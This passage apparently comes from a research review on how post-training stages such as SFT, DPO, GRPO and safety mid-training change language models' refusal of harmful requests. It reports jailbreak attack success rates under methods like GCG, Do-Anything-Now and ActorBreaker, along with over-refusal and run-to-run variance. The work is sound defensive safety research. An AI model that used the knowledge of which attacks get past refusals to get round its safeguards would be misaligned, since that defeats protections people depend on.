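| | SFT, then DPO | 2.9 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None added | 15.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| | SFT | 1.7 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 6.8 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
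| Apertus-8B-Instruct | None added | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 12.5 |
| | SFT | 3.0 | 2.3 | 13.4 | 14.2 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 1.4 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

SFT made all three models much harder to attack, but the OLMo model also began refusing over a quarter of the harmless requests in the HarmBench set. In this experiment, DPO improved the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. It reduced over-refusal on every model, lowered the attack success rate on OLMo and Apertus, and left it nearly unchanged on Llama.

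The measured rates probably overstate over-refusal. When safety experts who spoke the languages checked a sample of the prompts, they agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. The extra training also weakened other skills. OLMo's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 83.0% to 75.6% with SFT and recovered only to 76.2% with DPO.

### Why the results disagree

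The preference data are the most obvious reason DPO helped in one case and hurt in the others. Tülu 3 used ratings that didn't cover harmlessness, while Neuwinger and colleagues used a dataset built for safety, with answers the model had just learned to give. Their DPO stage also began from a model that refused too much, so it had a clear mistake to correct. Tülu 3's SFT model over-refused less, so DPO had less to correct, and the model's safety had more room to fall.

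Results also depend on the benchmark. Without Do-Anything-Now, the 8B Tülu model's average would have fallen by 3.9 points between SFT and the final model, about half the reported drop. At 70B, it would have fallen by 2.2 points instead of 6.1. A developer who tested only direct requests might have concluded that the later stages barely reduced safety.

Language can matter as much as the type of attack. Neuwinger and colleagues found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a larger model in the same family, answered none of 200 harmful HarmBench requests in the original English, but its ASR was 13.7% on the translated versions. English benchmarks like those in the Tülu 3 tests could miss changes between stages in how a model responds to harmful requests in other languages.

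The choice of judge can determine whether safety appears to decline after SFT. On SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku rated 3.0% of the OLMo SFT model's answers as unsafe, and only slightly more, 3.9%, for the final Instruct model. SORRY-Bench's own judge classified 14.2% of the SFT model's answers as fulfilling the request, and 24.1% of the final model's. The two judges have different thresholds. The later stages may have produced more answers that engage with a harmful request but give little dangerous help, which would count as fulfilled but not as unsafe.

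The Tülu 3 scores have a similar problem because WildGuard checked for refusal. A model that responds to a harmful request with safe advice can lose points on such a test. Janiak and colleagues found that their DPO model gave longer and more constructive refusals than their PPO model, so judges may be especially likely to disagree about DPO answers. This could explain some of the drop on Do-Anything-Now, but probably not all of it.

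### What a stage score can't isolate

Stage scores are useful for finding where a pipeline loses safety. They can't show which training method is to blame, because each stage changes several things at once. Let $S$ be a model's safety score, and let $T_m(\theta, D)$ be the model that method $m$ produces from checkpoint $\theta$ with data $D$. The change in the DPO stage is

$$S\big(T_{\text{DPO}}(\theta_{\text{SFT}}, D_{\text{pref}})\big) - S(\theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

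This compares DPO on one dataset with no further training. A comparison of DPO with SFT would need the same checkpoint and the same prompts and chosen answers for both:

$$S\big(T_{\text{DPO}}(\theta, D)\big) - S\big(T_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, D)\big)$$

Changing the data while keeping the same training method can produce differences as large as those between stages. Removing the safety datasets from Tülu 3's SFT stage lowered the 8B model's safety score by 18.4 points, about three times the drop in the DPO stage. If the developers had put the safety data in the DPO stage instead of the SFT stage, DPO might have looked like the method that teaches refusal when comparing scores by stage.

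In a side experiment, Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR on grade-school mathematics from both an SFT and a DPO checkpoint. Both models reached the same reward, but the one that started from SFT ended with a higher KL divergence from its starting checkpoint. RL directly after SFT might therefore disturb refusals more than the same RL after DPO.

Every released checkpoint was also selected from several candidates. The Tülu 3 developers chose the DPO mixture mainly for its average score over all skills, and they chose the final 8B checkpoint for its results in mathematics and instruction-following. They also trained the 70B SFT model with three random seeds, which gave averages over all skills ranging from 70.0 to 72.6, and kept the best one. A different choice at any stage could have led to a different safety score.

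Tülu 3 includes one direct comparison of PPO and DPO. Both methods used the same prompts, and PPO's reward model was trained on the same preferences that DPO used. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. The scores are averages over all skills, so they don't show which method preserved refusals better.

To help explain why safety fell with DPO, researchers could run a simple control that continues SFT from the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint on only the chosen answers from the DPO pairs. If safety fell by as much as it did with DPO, the chosen answers would be the likely cause. If safety held steady, the rejected answers and the DPO loss function would be more likely causes. Other researchers have rerun the OLMo 2 recipe with parts changed in a similar way.

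## Experiments that change one part of an open pipeline

Stage checkpoints come from a single run of a pipeline, so they can't show what would have happened with other data or another starting model. When developers also publish their data and code, other researchers can rerun the pipeline with one part changed. They can then attribute a difference in the result to that change, if the difference is larger than the usual variation between runs of the same recipe.

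The reruns below show how strongly safety depends on things that a comparison of training methods would have to control for, including the pretraining text, the training data and chance. None of them changes only the training method.

### Equal after SFT, unequal after DPO

*Similar Models Learn Differently* tests whether two models that behave alike after SFT also respond alike to the next stage. The researchers took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens (about 1% of the earlier total). Each copy got a different kind of text. For example, one got educational web pages, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

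Every copy then went through the same SFT on 100,000 Tülu-style examples, some of which taught refusals. The same DPO followed, on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of answers rated by AI. To measure the damage, the researchers defined refusal erosion as the refusal rate after SFT minus the rate after DPO:

$$E_b = R_b(\theta_{\text{SFT}}) - R_b(\theta_{\text{DPO}})$$

Here $R_b(\theta)$ is the percentage of harmful requests in test set $b$ that the model $\theta$ refuses. Erosion distinguishes a model that loses few refusals from one that only started with more. The table gives erosion in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

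| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, harmful half | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

After SFT, the web model refused 89.5% of the harmful requests and the safety model 88.2%. After DPO, they refused about 57% and 64%. A developer comparing refusal rates after SFT would have had no reason to choose the safety model. DPO changed the weights of both models by almost exactly the same amount, so a smaller weight change doesn't explain why the safety model kept more of its refusals.

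The order of the text also mattered. The researchers trained two more copies of the model on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, erosion was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first.

The text may not have to be about safety. Mathematical text and filtered web text gave no protection, but synthetic educational text gave some. After DPO, the model trained on the educational text refused at a rate not significantly different from the safety model's.

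The effect may also be small in fully trained models. When the researchers added the same 500 million tokens to a checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion, the difference in erosion fell to about half a point. The added text would need to be 40 billion tokens long to make up 1% of that model's pretraining.

The safety model also kept more unnecessary refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline requests that look harmful, its refusal rate fell 13.5 points less than the web model's. This gap is about as large as the safety model's biggest advantage on harmful requests. The two models' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. The safety text therefore seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to tell which requests to refuse.

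### DPO and GRPO from the same checkpoints

The researchers repeated the last stage with other data and with online RL, starting from the same SFT models. One repeat used DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Two others used GRPO with rewards for correct answers to arithmetic problems. The problems in one were to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and those in the other, called Countdown, were to combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the average erosion in percentage points.

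| Last stage | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |
| DPO, Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| GRPO, greatest common divisor | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| GRPO, Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 |

The safety model lost fewer refusals every time. The two models learned the arithmetic equally well, finishing at about 59% accuracy on common divisors and 40% on Countdown.

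The table also allows a rough comparison of methods, because every row uses the same starting models and measure of refusal. GRPO lowered refusal less than DPO on UltraFeedback did, but more than DPO on Chatbot Arena votes. The one exception was GRPO on common divisors with the safety model, which lowered refusal slightly less than DPO on Chatbot Arena votes. For the web model, changing the preference data changed the result by 23 points, while switching from DPO on UltraFeedback to GRPO changed it by 14 or 15. Much of the gap between the two DPO runs may come from their length, since the Chatbot Arena run had about 160 steps and the UltraFeedback run had 469, and the web model lost 0.06 to 0.07 points per step in both.

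The losses under GRPO are surprisingly large, given that Chen and colleagues found almost no loss of other abilities when they trained larger models with GRPO. One likely reason is that the OLMo model could barely find common divisors at the start, so GRPO had to change it a lot. The model was also small and pretrained on little text, which may have made its refusals easier to disrupt.

### How much two runs of one recipe differ

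Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much safety varies when the recipe stays the same. They started with 75 models from DataDecide, a public collection. Each model has 1 billion parameters, and there are three for each of 25 pretraining datasets, trained from different random seeds. They put each model through SFT on the Tülu 3 data, including its safety data, and then DPO. They did this twice per model, changing only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models.

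Each of the 150 models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. WildGuard labeled the answers, which gave the share of non-refusals for every model on every prompt. The researchers calculated how closely these shares agreed between pairs of models, with a correction for sampling noise. The last column of the table covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least 90% of the time, and shows how often the other model in the pair did the same.

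| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' success rates | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Which jailbreaks work depends mostly on the particular pretraining run. A second run on the same data produced a model whose weak points differed from the first's almost as much as those of a model pretrained on other data. Repeating SFT and DPO hardly changed the weak points. The pattern also held for smaller models and with other public safety data in place of Tülu 3's.

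Using the same random seed does not solve the problem. The researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, and the correlation between the three versions after SFT and DPO averaged only 0.844. Tiny differences in how GPUs carry out calculations were enough to make the training runs diverge.

These results limit what an experiment on one base model can show about individual attacks. HarmBench includes 91 human-written jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on a second model from the same pretraining run 67% of the time, but 27% of the time when the second model came from a different run on the same data. If an experiment on one base model finds that DPO leaves it especially open to role-play attacks, for example, the weakness may come more from that base model than from DPO.

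### What one run per method can show

Two models can have the same weak points and still differ in how often they fail to refuse. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed the models' average non-refusal rates separately. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretrained model within each dataset for 32%, and the order of examples in post-training for 19%.

Suppose that researchers train one base model with two methods, once each. If the base model raises or lowers both scores equally, its effect cancels out, but the effect of example order doesn't. Chang and colleagues found that a single model's average typically lies 3.44 points from the long-run average for its pretraining dataset. Splitting that error in proportion to the variances gives a standard deviation for example order of roughly

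$$3.44 \times \sqrt{\frac{19}{32+19}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 2.1 \approx 3.0$ points. If the two methods were equally good, their scores would still differ by more than 5.8 points about one time in twenty. Averaging three runs per method lowers that threshold to 3.4 points.

This is only a rough guide. The 19% estimate has a 95% interval from 11% to 37%, and the calculation assumes that every method varies as much as SFT followed by DPO. Models that refuse nearly everything probably vary less, because their scores are already near the limit. WildGuard also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, while a check of those labels suggested 28%.

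Still, the guide helps to interpret the earlier results. Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured GCG attack success rates of 14.3% for SFT and 13.3% for DPO on Llama-3-8B, a gap that a second run could easily reverse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem found a 26-point gap between plain SFT and ORPO on Llama-3.1-8B, which is much too large for example order to explain, even allowing for the differences in models and judges.

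More runs on one base model can't show whether the ranking would hold on another. Some pretrained models may suit DPO and others online RL, but Chang and colleagues could not measure this because all their models had the same post-training. If a base model's effect under one method were unrelated to its effect under the other, none of that effect would cancel when the methods were compared, and the threshold for a single run of each would rise to about 9.5 points. With six runs, an experimenter would therefore often learn more by training three base models once with each method than by training one base model three times with each.

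Chang and colleagues found something similar for pretraining data. In 23.4% of cases, comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the opposite order to comparing them using all six models from each.

### Removing data from SFT

Tülu 3 tested its SFT data by leaving out one part at a time. With all the data, the 8B model's safety score was 93.1. Only the removal of the safety datasets had a large effect, lowering the score by 18.4 points. The score rose to 93.5 without the mathematics data, 93.9 without the examples written for invented personas, and 95.2 without WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ordinary chat data may weaken refusals slightly, although a gain of two points from one run could be chance.

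In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for individual examples that make a model less safe. Their method rests on a simple approximation. If training on an example $x$ moves the weights a small step of size $\eta$, the loss on some unsafe answer $z$ becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(z;\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}(z;\theta) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)$$

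When the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on $x$ lowers the loss on the unsafe answer $z$. This makes $z$ more likely, even if $x$ looks harmless. The researchers used a small Qwen3 model to compute compressed gradients for all 939,343 Tülu 3 examples and compared them with the gradients of about 43,000 unsafe answers. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched most closely and called the rest SafeTulu.

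They then trained four pretrained or instruction-tuned models from other developers with SFT alone, using three seeds for each version of the data.

The table shows the ASR under GCG in percent. For the "judged" column, a language model rated how safe each example's content was, and the researchers removed the 20% rated least safe.

| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Random 20% removed | Judged 20% removed | SafeTulu |
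|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on all four models. The paper's headline figure of 22% is a relative reduction, equal to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B. On the 8B model, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 4.7 points, but removing examples at random lowered it by 2.0, so the filter may account for only part of the gain. Under ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 3 to 7 points. Over-refusal changed little, so the models weren't safer simply because they refused more.

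Oddly, the filter also removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two of the datasets that teach Tülu 3 models to refuse. The judge removed similar shares of both and barely helped the small models, so having fewer safety examples is probably not why SafeTulu worked. Which examples were removed may have mattered more. For instance, the gradient filter removed a refusal that only apologized and kept one that also suggested a legal alternative. The examples it removed from WildJailbreak were 21% shorter than those it kept. This fits the finding in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that natural responses to harmful requests work better than stock refusals, but Reddy and colleagues did not test this directly.

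On Llama-3.2-1B, the ASR fell steadily to 30.3% with 20% of the data removed, then rose to 39.0% with 40% removed, slightly above where it started. The experiment stopped after SFT, so it doesn't show whether the gain would remain after DPO.

### Leaving out the safety prompts

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that developed DOOR) changed the safety data in both SFT and online RL. They started from pretrained Qwen3 models and from copies given an extra stage of training, called mid-training, between pretraining and SFT. This stage used about 200 million tokens of documents and reasoning that the pretrained model had written about harmful and harmless requests. For the 4B model, mid-training alone cut the average ASR from 34.1% to 6.6%.

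The researchers ran SFT on 10,000 examples, either half safety and half general or all general. In one version, the model wrote the reasoning and answers itself, guided by reference answers. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them. The table gives the average ASR in percent over seven test sets.

| Starting model | Author of the SFT answers | Half safety data | No safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
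| Qwen3-1.7B, pretrained | Claude | 17.2 | 37.3 |
| | The model itself | 17.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mid-trained | The model itself | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | Claude | 22.8 | 29.1 |
| | The model itself | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, mid-trained | The model itself | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | Claude | 10.5 | 20.4 |
| | The model itself | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, mid-trained | The model itself | 3.4 | 5.1 |

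Leaving out the safety data did more harm when Claude had written the answers. On the pretrained models, leaving it out raised the ASR by 6 to 20 points with Claude's answers and changed it by −1 to +9 points with the models' own answers. This agrees with the evidence that training a model on its own answers disturbs its other behavior less.

SFT without safety data made the pretrained 4B model safer, lowering its ASR from 34.1% to 13.6%. This is probably partly because every training example included instructions that described the model as a safe assistant and told it to consider the consequences of its answers. The researchers used the same instructions in the safety tests.

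For online RL, Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO on 5,000 prompts, again either a mix of safety and general prompts or general prompts only. A judge scored answers to safety prompts for safety and helpfulness, and answers to general prompts only for how well they did the task. The run without safety prompts ended 13.2 points less safe than the mixed run when both started from the pretrained 4B model, but only 1.4 points less safe when both started from the mid-trained model.

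These differences, which the paper calls safety drops, are between the final scores of two runs, so they don't show that either model became less safe during training. The pretrained model began with an ASR of 34.1%, so it had much more to gain from a safety reward than the mid-trained model, which began at 6.6%. This partly explains why the mid-trained model's gap is small. The small gap still suggests that the mid-trained model kept most of its safety without a safety reward, unless the mixed run also made it less safe.

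On the pretrained 4B model, removing safety prompts made a difference of 13.2 points for GRPO and 2.8 points for SFT on the model's own answers. SFT without safety data still taught the model to reason about consequences, while GRPO without safety prompts rewarded only success at general tasks, so the larger difference doesn't mean GRPO is the more fragile method.

The details of imitation training can also have a large effect on safety. A further test on the 4B model used the same self-written reasoning data for ordinary SFT and for mid-training. Both train the model to predict the next token, but mid-training also includes prompt tokens in the loss and packs many examples into each long sequence. The average ASR was 22.8% after SFT and 7.5% after mid-training.
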